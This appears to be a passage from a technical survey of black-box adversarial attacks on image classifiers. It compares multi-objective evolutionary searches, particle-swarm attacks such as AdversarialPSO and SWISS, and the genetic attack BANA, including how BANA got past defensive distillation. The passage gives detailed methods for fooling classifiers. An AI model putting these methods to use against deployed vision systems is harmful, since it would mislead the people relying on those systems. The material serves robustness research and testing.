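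Fronts for image attacks may well have such a dent around the point where the label changes. Suppose a two-class classifier starts with log-odds of 4 for the true class (a probability of 0.98), and the log-odds fall by 1 for each unit of perturbation size. The probability falls slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again, and the label changes just past size 4, where the probability reaches 0.50. On a curve of this shape, a weighted sum of probability and size is lowest either at size 0 or somewhere above size 5.5, where the probability is already below 0.18. Whatever the weights, the smallest adversarial perturbation that a weighted sum can return is therefore almost 40% larger than the smallest one that exists. A tester can avoid this by minimising size only among candidates that already have a wrong label.

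### Two ways to state the trade-off

Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono (2019), in *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, believed that theirs was the first attack to keep the objectives separate. Their basic formulation minimises the true-class probability and the size of the perturbation $\rho$ together:

$$\min_{\rho}\ \big(\, h(x+\rho)_\kappa,\ \lVert \rho \rVert \,\big) .$$

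The unchanged image always belongs to this front, because no other candidate has a smaller perturbation. Suzuki and colleagues add it to the starting population to mark one end of the front. Adversarial examples appear only further along, so a search that refines the whole front uses some of its queries on images that don't fool the classifier.

Their other main formulation makes success a condition and trades off two measures of the perturbation:

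$$\min_{\rho}\ \big(\, \lVert \rho \rVert_0,\ \lVert \rho \rVert_1 \,\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x+\rho)_\kappa < T .$$

The L1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, so changes of +3, −2 and +6 give an L1 size of 11. Suzuki and colleagues chose this pair because they wanted the examples between those of the one-pixel attack, which changes very few pixels by a lot, and those of gradient attacks, which change every pixel slightly.

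They set $T$, the limit on the true class's score, to 0.2 for a ten-class network, which doesn't quite guarantee a wrong label. The true class could get 0.19 while the nine others get 0.09 each. A limit of 0.1 would guarantee it, since at least one of the other nine classes would have to score higher, but checking the label directly is simpler.

### How MOEA/D builds a front

Suzuki and colleagues searched with MOEA/D, a general-purpose algorithm that Zhang and Li (2007) designed. It splits the problem into many single-objective subproblems and solves them at the same time, using information from similar subproblems to solve each one. *Decomposition Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (2021), a survey of such methods, lists adversarial examples among their applications.

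Each subproblem has a vector of weights $\lambda$ that add up to 1, and it holds one candidate. Its neighbours are the subproblems with the closest weights; Suzuki and colleagues used ten. To compare candidates within a subproblem, they used the Tchebycheff score, where lower is better:

$$g(x \mid \lambda, z) = \max_i\ \lambda_i\, \lvert f_i(x) - z_i \rvert .$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the candidate's value on objective $i$, and $z_i$ is the best value any candidate has reached on that objective. The score is the candidate's largest shortfall from these best values, after each shortfall is weighted.

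This example compares three candidates for the same image, with the true-class probability as the first objective and the size as the second. The best values are 0.05 and 0.01, so $z = (0.05, 0.01)$. The lowest score in each column is in bold.

| Candidate | Weights (0.5, 0.5) | Weights (0.1, 0.9) | Weights (0.01, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint (0.90, 0.01) | 0.425 | 0.085 | **0.0085** |
| Medium (0.30, 0.04) | 0.125 | **0.027** | 0.0297 |
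| Strong (0.05, 0.10) | **0.045** | 0.081 | 0.0891 |

For example, the medium candidate falls short by 0.25 on probability and 0.03 on size. Multiplying these by weights of 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.025 and 0.027, and the candidate's score is the larger number, 0.027.

Because the Tchebycheff score counts only the worst shortfall, it can also select candidates in a dent. No weighted sum could select the candidate with a probability of 0.50 and a size of 0.07, but under weights of 0.1 and 0.9, its Tchebycheff score of 0.054 beats the faint candidate's 0.085 and the strong candidate's 0.081.

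In this example, equal weights select the strong candidate only because probabilities vary about ten times as much as sizes. If the first weight runs evenly from 0 to 1, the strong candidate is best for about 74% of the subproblems, the medium one for 23% and the faint one for 3%. The algorithm would then devote most of its population to the most visible perturbations. Dividing each shortfall by the range of its objective changes the shares to 23%, 52% and 25%. Zhang and Li showed in *MOEA/D* that normalising the objectives lets the algorithm handle very different scales. The score printed by Suzuki and colleagues does not include normalisation, although each changed pixel adds 1 to L0 and can add up to 765 to L1.

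To update a subproblem, the program goes through these steps:

1. It picks two other candidates, with a probability of 0.8 from the neighbours and otherwise from the whole population.
2. It makes a new candidate by differential evolution. Each value of the subproblem's own candidate either stays the same or moves by $F$ times the difference between the two others.
3. It sometimes mutates the new candidate with random shifts.
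4. It sends the new candidate to the classifier, which costs one query, and updates $z$ if the candidate sets a new best value.
5. It goes through the neighbours (or the whole population, if the partners came from there) in random order, and replaces the first candidate that scores no better than the new one under that candidate's own weights.

When there is a probability limit, a candidate that meets it always beats one that doesn't. If neither meets it, the one closer to the limit wins.

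Neighbours help because similar images solve subproblems with similar weights. A candidate made for weights of 0.10 and 0.90 may fit better at 0.12 and 0.88, and step 5 can move it there without another query. Suzuki and colleagues allow only one replacement per new candidate, so a single good image can't fill a whole stretch of the front. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (2021) describes the same scheme for attacking networks that estimate distance from a single photograph.

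### One image and about 100,000 queries

In their first experiment, Suzuki and colleagues searched for trade-offs between L0 and L1 on one CIFAR-10 image, a frog that a small convolutional network labelled correctly with 99.3% confidence. They treated each of the image's 3,072 colour values as a separate variable and ran a population of 500 for 1,000 generations.

They also spread out the starting population by dividing it into eight groups, with limits ranging from 0.5% of the pixels and changes of up to 200 steps to 95% of the pixels and changes of up to 16 steps. The final front held adversarial examples that changed between 15 and just over 400 of the 1,024 pixels. The network labelled the three examples they show as "deer", with 42% to 50% confidence.

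This version of MOEA/D updates only about a fifth of its 500 subproblems in each generation. It takes the best candidate for each of the two objectives and chooses the rest by tournament. Zhang, Liu and Li (2009) proposed this selective way of dividing computing effort between subproblems in *The performance of a new version of MOEA/D*. The search therefore uses about 100 queries per generation, or 100,000 over the whole run, plus 500 for the starting population. The total is five to eight times the one-pixel attack's average on CIFAR-10 networks.

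Whether 100,500 queries is too many depends on how much of the front the tester uses. The search takes about 200 queries per useful candidate if all 500 final candidates are useful, but 100,500 if the tester wants only one.

The front is narrower than the starting population, which included candidates with five or fewer changed pixels. Crossover may explain why the front has no candidates with so few changes. If three candidates each change 15 different pixels, their child can change up to 45, so differential evolution on colour values tends to change pixels that were untouched.

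L0 and L1 may also conflict less than the experiment suggests. In a linear classifier, the most effective way to lower the true class's lead for a given L1 size is to put all the change into the most sensitive values until they reach 0 or 255. This also keeps the number of changed pixels low, so the two goals would barely conflict. Deep networks aren't linear, but some of the candidates with hundreds of changed pixels may come from an unfinished search and not from a real trade-off. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions aren't guaranteed to be optimal. A tester who wants to compare a few strong changes with many faint ones would do better to pair L0 with L2 or L∞, which are both smaller when the same total change is spread over more pixels.

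The experiment used one image and one small network, so it shows that such a front can be found, but not how often the method works.

### Sorting by dominance and spacing

NSGA-II, which Deb and colleagues published in 2002, ranks candidates without weights. It pools the parents and children and sorts them into layers. The top layer contains every candidate that no other candidate dominates, the next contains those that no candidate dominates once the top layer is removed, and so on. The algorithm then fills the next population from the top layer down.

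When a layer has more candidates than there are places left, NSGA-II keeps those with the most space around them. For each objective, it divides the gap between a candidate's two neighbours in the layer by the objective's range, then adds the results to get the candidate's spacing. Suppose a near-duplicate with a probability of 0.28 and a size of 0.045 joins the three candidates from the table. The medium candidate has a spacing of $0.62/0.85 + 0.035/0.09 = 1.12$, and the near-duplicate has $0.25/0.85 + 0.06/0.09 = 0.96$. If only three can stay, NSGA-II drops the near-duplicate.

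The two candidates at the ends of the front get an infinite distance, so they have priority over the other candidates in their layer. This suits a designer who wants to see the full range of options, but in an attack it keeps the faint candidate even though the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.90.

MOEA/D needs a sensible scale for the objectives, but rescaling doesn't affect NSGA-II's layers because they depend only on which candidate is better on each objective. However, sorting gives little guidance once most of the population is in the top layer. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* combines this sorting with CMA-ES. It ranks 50 candidates into layers, shuffles each layer to encourage exploration, and updates CMA-ES using the top 30%. If the top layer has more than 15 members, the update uses a random sample of them, and candidates that fool the classifier are no more likely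 to be selected than the others in that layer.

In *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021) tried NSGA-II and a similar algorithm, SPEA2, on two large images from ImageNet. Both algorithms fooled the networks, but neither reduced the L2 size of the perturbation to an acceptable level. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the number of variables. Another possible reason is a shortage of queries, since their 50 candidates and 200 generations give an attack 10,000 queries, or 200 for each place on the front.

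### Putting success first

An attacker doesn't value the two objectives equally. A faint perturbation is useless if it doesn't change the label, and once the label is wrong, lowering the true-class probability further helps little. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2023) described a similar problem in attacks with several goals, such as fooling several networks with one image. A plain multi-objective search tends to put equal effort into all the goals, including those it has already met.

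Williams and Li (2023), in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, changed the definition of dominance to match the attacker's priorities. Under their rule, candidate A dominates candidate B in any of these cases:

- A is adversarial and B isn't.
- Both are adversarial, and A has the smaller L2 size.
- Neither is adversarial, and A has the lower loss, which means it is closer to success.

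Suppose the classifier mislabels the medium and strong candidates from the table but not the faint one. Ordinary dominance can't rank the three. Williams and Li's rule puts the two successful candidates ahead of the faint one, and ranks the medium candidate above the strong one because it changes the image less.

Apart from exact ties, the rule ranks every pair of candidates, so each layer in the sorting contains a single candidate and there is no longer a front. The method therefore searches with a single ordering, although Williams and Li describe it as a search for a set of trade-offs. It first finds an adversarial example, then shrinks the change to the image. This is the same as minimising the size of the change under the condition that the label is wrong, so the method doesn't have the weighted sum's problem with dents.

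The attack limits its changes to 24 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 150 on ImageNet. In each chosen pixel, every colour channel either stays the same or moves to one end of its range. Williams and Li drop L0 as a separate objective because changing fewer channels gives a smaller L2 size. The two measures can still rank perturbations differently. Before clipping, changing all three channels in two pixels gives an L2 size of $\sqrt{6}$, while changing one channel in each of three pixels gives only $\sqrt{3}$.

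The population has two members. Crossover swaps some pixels between them, and mutation moves some of the changed pixels to new places. When Williams and Li removed crossover, performance stayed the same. They had expected crossover to matter little because such a small population soon converges, after which the search relies on mutation. The method is therefore close to a random local search.

To test the new rule, they also ran the attack with ordinary dominance. On a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network, with and without a defence that adds random noise, ordinary dominance cut the success rate of targeted attacks from over 83% to 9% or less. Untargeted attacks lost only one to four percentage points, but their average L2 figure rose from between 7 and 8 to between 15 and 17. (These figures can't be ordinary L2 sizes, because 24 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 allow at most 8.5. If they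 are squared, which would fit, the perturbations became roughly 40% to 55% longer.)

This is strong evidence against using ordinary dominance with two candidates, but weaker evidence against Pareto search in general. Two candidates are too few to represent a Pareto front, and a candidate with very few changes can hold one of the two places no matter how weak its attack is. A population of 50 might lose much less.

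The rule alone doesn't explain the small perturbations either. Williams and Li added it to Sparse-RS, an existing random search, and that version had almost the same success rates on this network, but its L2 figures were between 13 and 17, about as high as with ordinary dominance. The rule seems to help only when combined with their own attack's way of making new candidates.

### Five variants on the same images

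In *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2024) compared one single-objective search with four multi-objective ones that shared the same encoding and ways of making new candidates. They attacked five ImageNet networks (VGG-16, VGG-19 and three sizes of ResNet) on 150 images, and ran each combination of search, network and image ten times, for a total of 37,500 runs.

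A candidate is a list of pixels to change, with a new colour for each. It starts with one or a few entries. Each variation adds entries, deletes one, or changes a colour by differential evolution, with equal probability. The population has 20 members, and the search runs for up to 600 generations, or about 12,000 queries. Once the search finds an adversarial example, it continues for 20 more generations to look for a better one.

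All five variants minimise the gap between the two highest class probabilities until the label flips, then try to raise the probability of the wrong label. The multi-objective variants also minimise the number of changed pixels. They use NSGA-II, MOEA/D, NSGA-III and AGE-MOEA. The last two are designed for problems with more objectives. NSGA-III spreads candidates along preset directions, and AGE-MOEA estimates the shape of the front.

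The single-objective search had the highest success rate, and the difference was statistically significant. It was also the fastest. MOEA/D had the same median success rate, 100%, but failed more often on the harder cases. NSGA-II, which minimises the number of changed pixels, changed the fewest.

The single-objective search changed the second-fewest pixels, although its fitness function did not reward changing fewer. It did better than three of the four multi-objective variants on both success rate and pixel count. The shared encoding probably explains much of this, because lists that start with so few entries and grow slowly tend to stay short whatever the fitness function rewards.

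Bartlett and colleagues also tried a cleanup after the search. The program picks a changed pixel at random and moves its colour back towards the original in steps of 20%, for as long as the label stays wrong. If the pixel gets all the way back, it drops off the list. The results for one photograph, of a Welsh springer spaniel, show how much this can matter:

| Search | Pixels changed | Pixels after cleanup | Cleanup rounds |
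|---|---|---|---|
| Single-objective | 28 | 3 | 85 |
| NSGA-II | 16 | 2 | 47 |
| NSGA-III | 20 | 5 | 48 |
| AGE-MOEA | 48 | 9 | 102 |
| MOEA/D | 6,098 | 3 | 7,739 |

Each round takes at most about five queries, so reducing the single-objective result from 28 pixels to 3 took no more than about 425 extra queries. NSGA-II's lead shrank from 12 pixels to one. These figures come from a single image, but Bartlett and colleagues found that the cleanup reduced the changes for all five variants. The cleanup uses only labels, so it also works when the classifier returns no probabilities.

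It isn't clear why MOEA/D changed thousands of pixels. Bartlett and colleagues used a version that adds up weighted objectives instead of using the Tchebycheff score, but they didn't test whether that was the cause. Their result is stronger evidence against this implementation than against decomposition in general.

Many of the changed pixels turned black, which makes them easier to notice. Bartlett and colleagues suggest adding colour change as a third objective, but their crossover formula is at least part of the cause. If another candidate in the formula doesn't change a given pixel, the program uses black for that candidate instead of the pixel's original colour. When none of the three other candidates changes the pixel, which must be common with short lists and 50,176 pixels, the formula gives exactly black. Using the original colour plus some noise would avoid this without a third objective.

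The success rates may also be too high for ordinary images, because Bartlett and colleagues kept only images that VGG-19 labelled correctly with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9. They chose this range partly because more confident predictions may be hard to flip, but many ordinary images get a higher confidence. The comparison between variants is still fair.

### When a front is worth its queries

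Several of these attacks build a front and then keep one candidate from it. Deng and colleagues' attack, MOEA-APGA, evolves a varied set of perturbations for a targeted attack on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and then filters the set to select one perturbation for the final image. Bartlett and colleagues choose the successful candidate with the fewest changed pixels, while Wang and colleagues (2021) choose the successful candidate with the smallest L1 size.

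If the tester knows the selection rule in advance, the search could use it from the start, as Williams and Li do, and spend no queries on the rest of the front. The one argument for building the whole front anyway is that candidates with very different trade-offs may keep the search from getting stuck, and a good final image may descend from a candidate that the selection rule would have eliminated early. None of these studies isolates that effect. In the comparison by Bartlett and colleagues, NSGA-II's advantage in pixels is consistent with this argument, but its lower success rate isn't.

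Later work on MOEA-APGA concentrated on efficiency. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *An Adversarial Attack Based on Multi-objective Optimization in the Black-Box Scenario*, described the existing approach as too inefficient for colour images. Their second version used a new objective function and new rules for evolving the population, and it had a higher success rate than ZOO with fewer queries. Because ZOO is so inefficient, this comparison doesn't show that multi-objective search is efficient.

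A tester can often get a rough picture of the trade-off by running a single-objective search at several limits on the size of the change. Judging by the medians that Qiu and colleagues found for CMA-ES on ResNet-50, one attack at each of their five bounds would take around 2,000 queries on a typical image and show the bound at which the attack starts to succeed. An example that works at a tight bound also counts at every looser one, so the tester can skip some of the runs. Suzuki and colleagues used about 50 times as many queries to find their Pareto front. They attacked a different network and measured size differently, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but the difference is large enough to matter.

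Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) also favour limiting visible change over searching for a Pareto front. They studied universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a classifier when added to many different images. Gupta and colleagues had tried both approaches on this problem in 2024 and found the constrained search better. (One sentence in the 2026 paper reverses that result, but the rest of the paper agrees with it.) Wang and colleagues argue that a limit helps by ruling out every pattern that is too visible, which leaves a smaller space to search. They didn't run a Pareto search themselves, so the experimental evidence for the preference still comes from the 2024 work.

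Its method has a feature that testers could borrow. The fitness is

$$\Gamma(\rho) - c\,\max(0,\ \lVert \rho \rVert - \epsilon_g),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the misclassification rate on a batch of 64 images, $c$ is a fixed penalty factor, and the limit $\epsilon_g$ shrinks from 85 to 35 over 64 generations. Halfway through, it is about 55. The size of the perturbation fell from about 110 to about 40 during the run, while the misclassification rate stayed high. A tester who saves the best pattern every few generations gets attacks of many different sizes from one single-objective run. They won't form a true Pareto front, since the search gives each size only a few generations, but they may be close enough to decide which sizes deserve a longer search.

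Searching for a full Pareto front may also be worthwhile for a universal perturbation, because the finished pattern works on new images without further search. A run that tests 50 candidates on 64 images each for 64 generations takes about 205,000 queries. The resulting pattern lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. If one search serves thousands of images, even ten times as many queries could be reasonable.

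For a single image, a front is most useful when the tester can't set the limit beforehand. Numerical sizes are a poor guide to what people notice, so a tester might show viewers several adversarial images and ask which changes they can see. A front also suits a tester who wants to know whether a network is more sensitive to a few strong changes or to many faint ones, and who can make many queries by running the network on their own machine. In both cases, it is better to require the wrong label, as in Suzuki and colleagues' L0 and L1 formulation, so that every image on the front is usable.

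A Pareto front is much less useful when the aim is a success rate at a fixed perturbation bound, which is what most benchmarks report. Perturbations within the bound count the same whatever their size, and one success per image is enough. A tester with 10,000 queries per image would do better to use them all on one objective and reduce the perturbation afterwards if its size matters.

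## Searching with particle swarms

A tester with a single fitness score can also search with a particle swarm, which moves its candidates, called particles, instead of replacing them. Roith and colleagues trace the first use of a swarm in adversarial attacks to Sharif and colleagues' 2016 work on face recognition.

### Velocity and position

Kennedy and Eberhart proposed particle swarm optimisation in 1995 as a model of how flocks of birds look for food. Each particle $i$ has a position $x_i$, which here is a candidate image, and a velocity $v_i$ with one entry for every pixel value. In each round the program computes

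$$v_i \leftarrow w\,v_i + c_g r_g\,(g - x_i) + c_p r_p\,(p_i - x_i), \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + v_i .$$

Here $g$ is the best position that any particle has found, and $p_i$ is the best that particle $i$ has found. The random numbers $r_g$ and $r_p$ lie between 0 and 1, and the weights $c_g$ and $c_p$ set the average strength of the pulls toward $g$ and $p_i$.

The first term is inertia, which carries over part of the previous movement. Neither pull acts on a particle at the swarm's best position, because $g$ and $p_i$ are both there, so only inertia keeps it moving. A higher inertia weight $w$ favours wide exploration over settling down. Shi and Eberhart found that lowering $w$ steadily during the run helps. Clerc and Kennedy instead multiplied the whole velocity by a constant, the constriction factor, to stop the swarm from converging too early.

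The pull towards $g$ shares the swarm's best find with every particle, and the pull towards $p_i$ keeps the particles from all converging on the same place. The balance depends on the weights, which papers number differently. *They Might Not Be Giants* (Mosli, Wright and colleagues, 2019) uses $c_1$ for the pull towards the swarm's best, while *mFI-PSO* (Shu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the pull towards the particle's own best. Anyone who copies settings from one paper into another program should first check which weight is which.

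Shu and colleagues set $w = 0.6$ and both weights to 2. If a particle is at rest and both best positions lie at the same point, the two pulls add up, on average, to twice the distance to that point, so the particle lands as far beyond it as it started in front of it. With these settings, the particles keep swinging around a good position and test both sides of it.

If a particle, its own best position and the swarm's best position all have the same value at some pixel, and the particle's velocity there is zero, the update equations leave that pixel unchanged. Once velocities at a pixel are zero, the swarm can change it only if its particles already have different values there. The starting positions therefore matter more than in a search that adds new noise in every round.

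### How AdversarialPSO works

Mosli and colleagues built their attack, AdversarialPSO, on these equations but changed several parts. The fitness, which the search maximises, is

$$\text{fitness} = \lvert p_0 - p_1 \rvert - \frac{c}{n}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert_2 .$$

In an untargeted attack, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the original class's scores before and after the change. A targeted attack uses the target class's scores instead. The absolute value in the printed formula also rewards untargeted candidates that make the classifier more confident in the original class. If the original score is 0.55, a candidate that raises it to 0.95 gets 0.40 before the penalty, while one that lowers it to 0.20 gets 0.35. A reimplementation of the untargeted attack should use the drop in score, $p_0 - p_1$, as the text describes.

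The second term penalises large perturbations only very slightly. If $n$ is the number of values in the image and $c = 1$, the penalty for a CIFAR-10 perturbation with an L2 size of 1.4 is less than 0.0005. This can decide between candidates that otherwise score almost the same, but it won't guide the search. Other parts of the attack do most of the controlling of perturbation size.

Each particle starts as the original image with a random subset of its values changed. The "change rate" sets the size of this subset, so the CIFAR-10 setting of 0.05 changes 154 of the 3,072 values. For CIFAR-10, the attack uses 10 particles, with a weight of 2.0 for the swarm's best position and 0.5 for each particle's own best position.

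The biggest departure from the standard method is that AdversarialPSO uses the velocity only for its direction. Here is one update of one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original image has 0.49 at this point, the particle is at 0.50, the swarm's best has 0.55 and the particle's own best has 0.48. With no inertia and both random factors at 0.5,

$$v = 2.0 \times 0.5 \times (0.55 - 0.50) + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0.48 - 0.50) = 0.05 - 0.005 = +0.045 .$$

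The program keeps the plus sign and discards the 0.045. It then multiplies the step size, 0.05, by a new random number, say 0.6, and moves the value up by 0.03, to 0.53. Finally it clips the result to the perturbation bound around the original and to the range from 0 to 1. With a bound of 0.15 the value may lie anywhere between 0.34 and 0.64, so 0.53 stands. (The default bound of 0.05 would allow at most 0.54, and no particle could have found a best value of 0.55.)

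Fixing the step length stops a distant best position from causing a huge jump, but it also weakens the pull of the particle's own best. In this example, the particle moves down in only 5% of draws, when the random factor for its own best is more than ten times the factor for the swarm's best. Mosli and colleagues also noticed this imbalance. They got better results on CIFAR-10 by starting with a strong pull towards each particle's own best and shifting the weight towards the swarm's best as the search went on.

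Three additions to the basic moves take little extra computation. At the start of every round, one particle returns to the original image and takes one step towards the swarm's best, which can turn up an adversarial example very close to the original. The program also tests the centre of the swarm. Occasionally it mutates a particle by changing a random subset of its values, which can make the search start varying pixels again after the whole swarm has agreed on them.

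If the best fitness doesn't improve for five rounds in a row, the program doubles both the step size and the perturbation bound. After 15 stalled rounds, the bound has grown from 0.05 to 0.40, or 102 steps of an 8-bit value. The search stops after 20 stalled rounds. The full attack's success rates therefore don't correspond to a single L∞ bound, so a reader can't compare them directly with rates from an attack that keeps its bound fixed.

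Once the search has found an adversarial example, the reduction stage reduces unnecessary changes to the image. The program goes through the changed values one at a time, moves each halfway back to the original, and checks the label. If the label reverts, the program undoes the last move and stops. In the printed procedure, values later in the list therefore keep their full changes, even if some of those changes contribute nothing. Undoing the move and continuing through the list would remove more of the change, but it would take more queries.

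### More particles or more rounds

Mosli and colleagues used 100 random CIFAR-10 images to test the effect of swarm size. They switched off the bound-doubling and reduction and set the change rate to 0.1. The last column gives the calculated L2 size of a perturbation that moves exactly a tenth of the values by the full bound.

| Particles | L∞ bound | Success | Mean queries | Mean L2 size | A tenth of values at the bound |
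|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 63% | 215 | 2.57 | 2.63 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 90% | 912 | 2.42 | 2.63 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 96% | 1,618 | 2.40 | 2.63 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 90% | 2,184 | 1.72 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 83% | 2,764 | 1.30 | 1.31 |

At the bound of 0.15, going from 10 to 50 particles raised the success rate by 27 points but took about four times as many queries. Going from 50 to 100 added only six points, which could be partly luck with only 100 images. All three swarms needed roughly 16 to 22 rounds, so the number of queries grew almost in proportion to the number of particles.

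A tester with 900 queries could run one swarm of 50 particles or about four swarms of 10, each from a new random start. If each small swarm had an independent 63% chance of success, at least one of the four would succeed on 98% of images. The real figure would be lower because some images are harder than others. Mosli and colleagues didn't compare these options, so their results don't show that one large swarm is the better use of 900 queries. That comparison is worth making before choosing a larger swarm.

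The last two columns are very close, which suggests that the attack changes about a tenth of the values, nearly all of them by the full amount, and that all the particles work on the same tenth. The printed pseudocode fits this, since it draws the list of values once, before the loop over the particles. If each particle drew its own list, 100 particles would together cover the whole image. If they do share a list, a larger swarm helps by trying more combinations of increases and decreases on the same 307 values, while a restart with a new list could change values that extra particles can't.

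With 10 particles and a bound of 0.15, raising the change rate from 0.1 to 1.0, where every value changes, cut the attack's success rate from 63% to 43%. Mosli and colleagues attribute this to the distance penalty, but at these sizes the penalty should be about 0.002, too small to explain a 20-point drop. More likely, 10 particles can't tune 3,072 values as well as 307 in about 20 rounds.

### Targeted attacks and the price of reduction

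For targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, Mosli and colleagues took 111 images and aimed each at all nine wrong labels, for a total of 999 attacks. They removed the early stop and allowed 300 rounds. AdversarialPSO succeeded in 71.97% of the attacks, averaging 6,512 queries and an L2 size of 2.93. ZOO, which estimates the gradient one value at a time, succeeded in 96.8% with an L2 size of 0.40, but it used 128,000 queries. AdversarialPSO therefore used about one-twentieth as many queries as ZOO, but it failed nine times as often and left perturbations seven times as large.

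Many of the swarm's queries seem to go to the reduction stage. Ten particles, the two extra tests and about one mutation make 13 queries per round, or a maximum of 3,900 in 300 rounds. The average total is 6,512, so reduction probably took at least 2,600 queries on average. A tester who only needs to know whether the label can be changed would avoid a large share of the queries by skipping that stage.

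On CIFAR-10, AdversarialPSO had a small advantage over GenAttack, the genetic algorithm from 2018. In untargeted attacks, AdversarialPSO used 1,224 queries and succeeded 99.6% of the time, while GenAttack used 1,360 and succeeded 98.1% of the time. Because AdversarialPSO can also widen its own bound, this result is not good evidence that swarm movement works better than crossover and mutation on images of that size.

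### SWISS

The companion method in the same paper has the name SWISS, for "Swarms With Individual Search Spaces". It asks which part of an image matters to the classifier, and it works like this:

1. The program divides the list of pixel values into consecutive chunks of random length, one for each particle.
2. Each particle takes the original image and changes its whole chunk as far as the range from 0 to 1 permits.
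3. The program keeps the chunks whose change makes the classifier err, and discards the rest.
4. It goes back to the original image, divides the chunks it kept among the particles, and repeats.
5. When no smaller region works, it restores any values whose change wasn't needed and shrinks the remaining changes.

With many particles, each chunk may be too small to flip the label on its own. So if a large swarm goes five rounds without progress, the program removes 10% of its particles, which makes the remaining chunks longer. With two particles, the method is close to a binary search. But starting with two is risky, because both halves of an image may contain something important, in which case the program keeps both and gets no further.

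Mosli and colleagues used three particles for untargeted attacks. On CIFAR-10, SWISS succeeded on 99.8% of images. It used 2,457 queries, about twice as many as AdversarialPSO, and produced larger perturbations (2.32 against 1.41). In step 5, restoring whole values before shrinking the others cut the number of queries by almost a third.

It succeeded in only 31.93% of targeted attacks, with an average of 45,308 queries. This makes sense because pushing a third of an image to extreme values easily changes its label but is not especially likely to change it to a chosen one.

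SWISS runs on particle-swarm code but otherwise has little in common with a particle swarm. Its particles have no velocity and are not attracted to each other's discoveries, and the method searches by elimination. The chunks it finds may not be "salient features", as claimed. If pushing a chunk to black or white flips the label, the classifier may normally rely on that region, or the extreme colours there may just look like something else.

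### Attacks that borrow the name or the method

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *A Black-Box Attack on Neural Networks Based on Swarm Evolutionary Algorithm*, describe an attack called BANA. Despite the title, it has no velocities and no best positions. It is a genetic algorithm with tournament selection, value-by-value crossover and normally distributed mutation, and Liu and colleagues call it that themselves when they set out the steps. Readers who count swarm attacks by title will count one too many. (Jiang and colleagues later combined genetic and swarm steps in a single attack.)

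BANA's fitness, which it minimises, is the distance from the original plus a penalty:

$$F = D(x, x') + M \cdot \max(\text{margin},\ 0) .$$

The margin is the true class's lead, or the target class's deficit in a targeted attack, and $M$ is a large number. While the attack is failing, the penalty dominates, so the search mainly tries to change the label. Once the label flips, the penalty is zero and the search only minimizes the distance.

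This comes close to Williams and Li's rule of putting success first, but doesn't guarantee that a successful candidate beats an unsuccessful one. Suppose $M$ is 1,000. A successful candidate at distance 3 has a fitness of 3. A candidate at distance 1.5 that the model still labels correctly by a margin of 0.001 has a fitness of 2.5, so the program ranks it higher and may save it as the best image found. Comparing the labels first avoids the problem.

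On CIFAR-10, BANA ran 200 candidates for 200 rounds, or 40,000 queries, against a small network with 77.8% accuracy. It succeeded on every image in both untargeted and targeted attacks, with average L2 sizes of 0.82 and 2.33. Because the attack has no perturbation bound, these sizes are a better measure of its performance than the 100% success rate. A gradient attack by Carlini and Wagner, with full access to a comparable network, achieved an untargeted size of 0.33. For ImageNet, Liu and colleagues show only a few example pictures.

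BANA also got past defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks harder to attack. Against a distilled CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded in all untargeted attacks and 99.89% of targeted ones, though the average sizes rose to 1.26 and 4.18. Liu and colleagues suggest the randomness of the search explains this. It seems more likely that the defence mainly interferes with gradients, which BANA doesn't use.

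*mFI-PSO* uses a particle swarm in a white-box attack. Shu and colleagues use the network's gradients to find the pixel values to which its output is most sensitive, then use the swarm to choose changes to only those values. The swarm is useful because it can handle almost any fitness function, including ones with kinks and flat regions. For example, a user can ask for an image that the network mislabels with a chosen confidence $P$. The main part of the fitness, where lower is again better, is then the gap between $P$ and the score of the highest-scoring wrong class, as long as that class ranks first or second.

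This works if $P$ is high but not if it is close to the minimum of 0.5. Suppose a user asks for 0.5. An image that the network still labels correctly, with 0.51 for the true class and 0.49 for a wrong one, has a gap of only 0.01. It ranks above an image that the network mislabels with a score of 0.60, which has a gap of 0.10.

*Attacking Black-Box Image Classifiers with Particle Swarm Optimization* (2019) uses two variants of particle swarm search and reaches a targeted success rate of up to 96.0%. That is far above AdversarialPSO's 71.97%, but it is a best case, and the attack also screens the target images, which can raise the success rate without improving the search.

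### Consensus-based optimisation

The consensus-based method that Roith and colleagues applied to image attacks in 2025 drops both the velocity and the memory of past positions. In each round, it computes one weighted average of the current particles, the consensus point:

$$c = \frac{\sum_n x_n\, e^{-\alpha f(x_n)}}{\sum_n e^{-\alpha f(x_n)}} .$$

Here $f$ is a loss that the attack minimises, so particles with lower losses get larger weights. Suppose three particles have values of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 at one pixel, with losses of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. The consensus point is at 0.539 if $\alpha$ is 10, and at 0.5497, almost exactly on the best particle, if $\alpha$ is 50. With a very large $\alpha$, the consensus point is therefore similar to the swarm's best position in the standard method, except that it covers only the current round.

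Every particle then drifts towards $c$ and receives some random noise:

$$x_n \leftarrow x_n - \tau\lambda\,(x_n - c) + \sqrt{\tau}\,\sigma\,(x_n - c)\,\xi_n .$$

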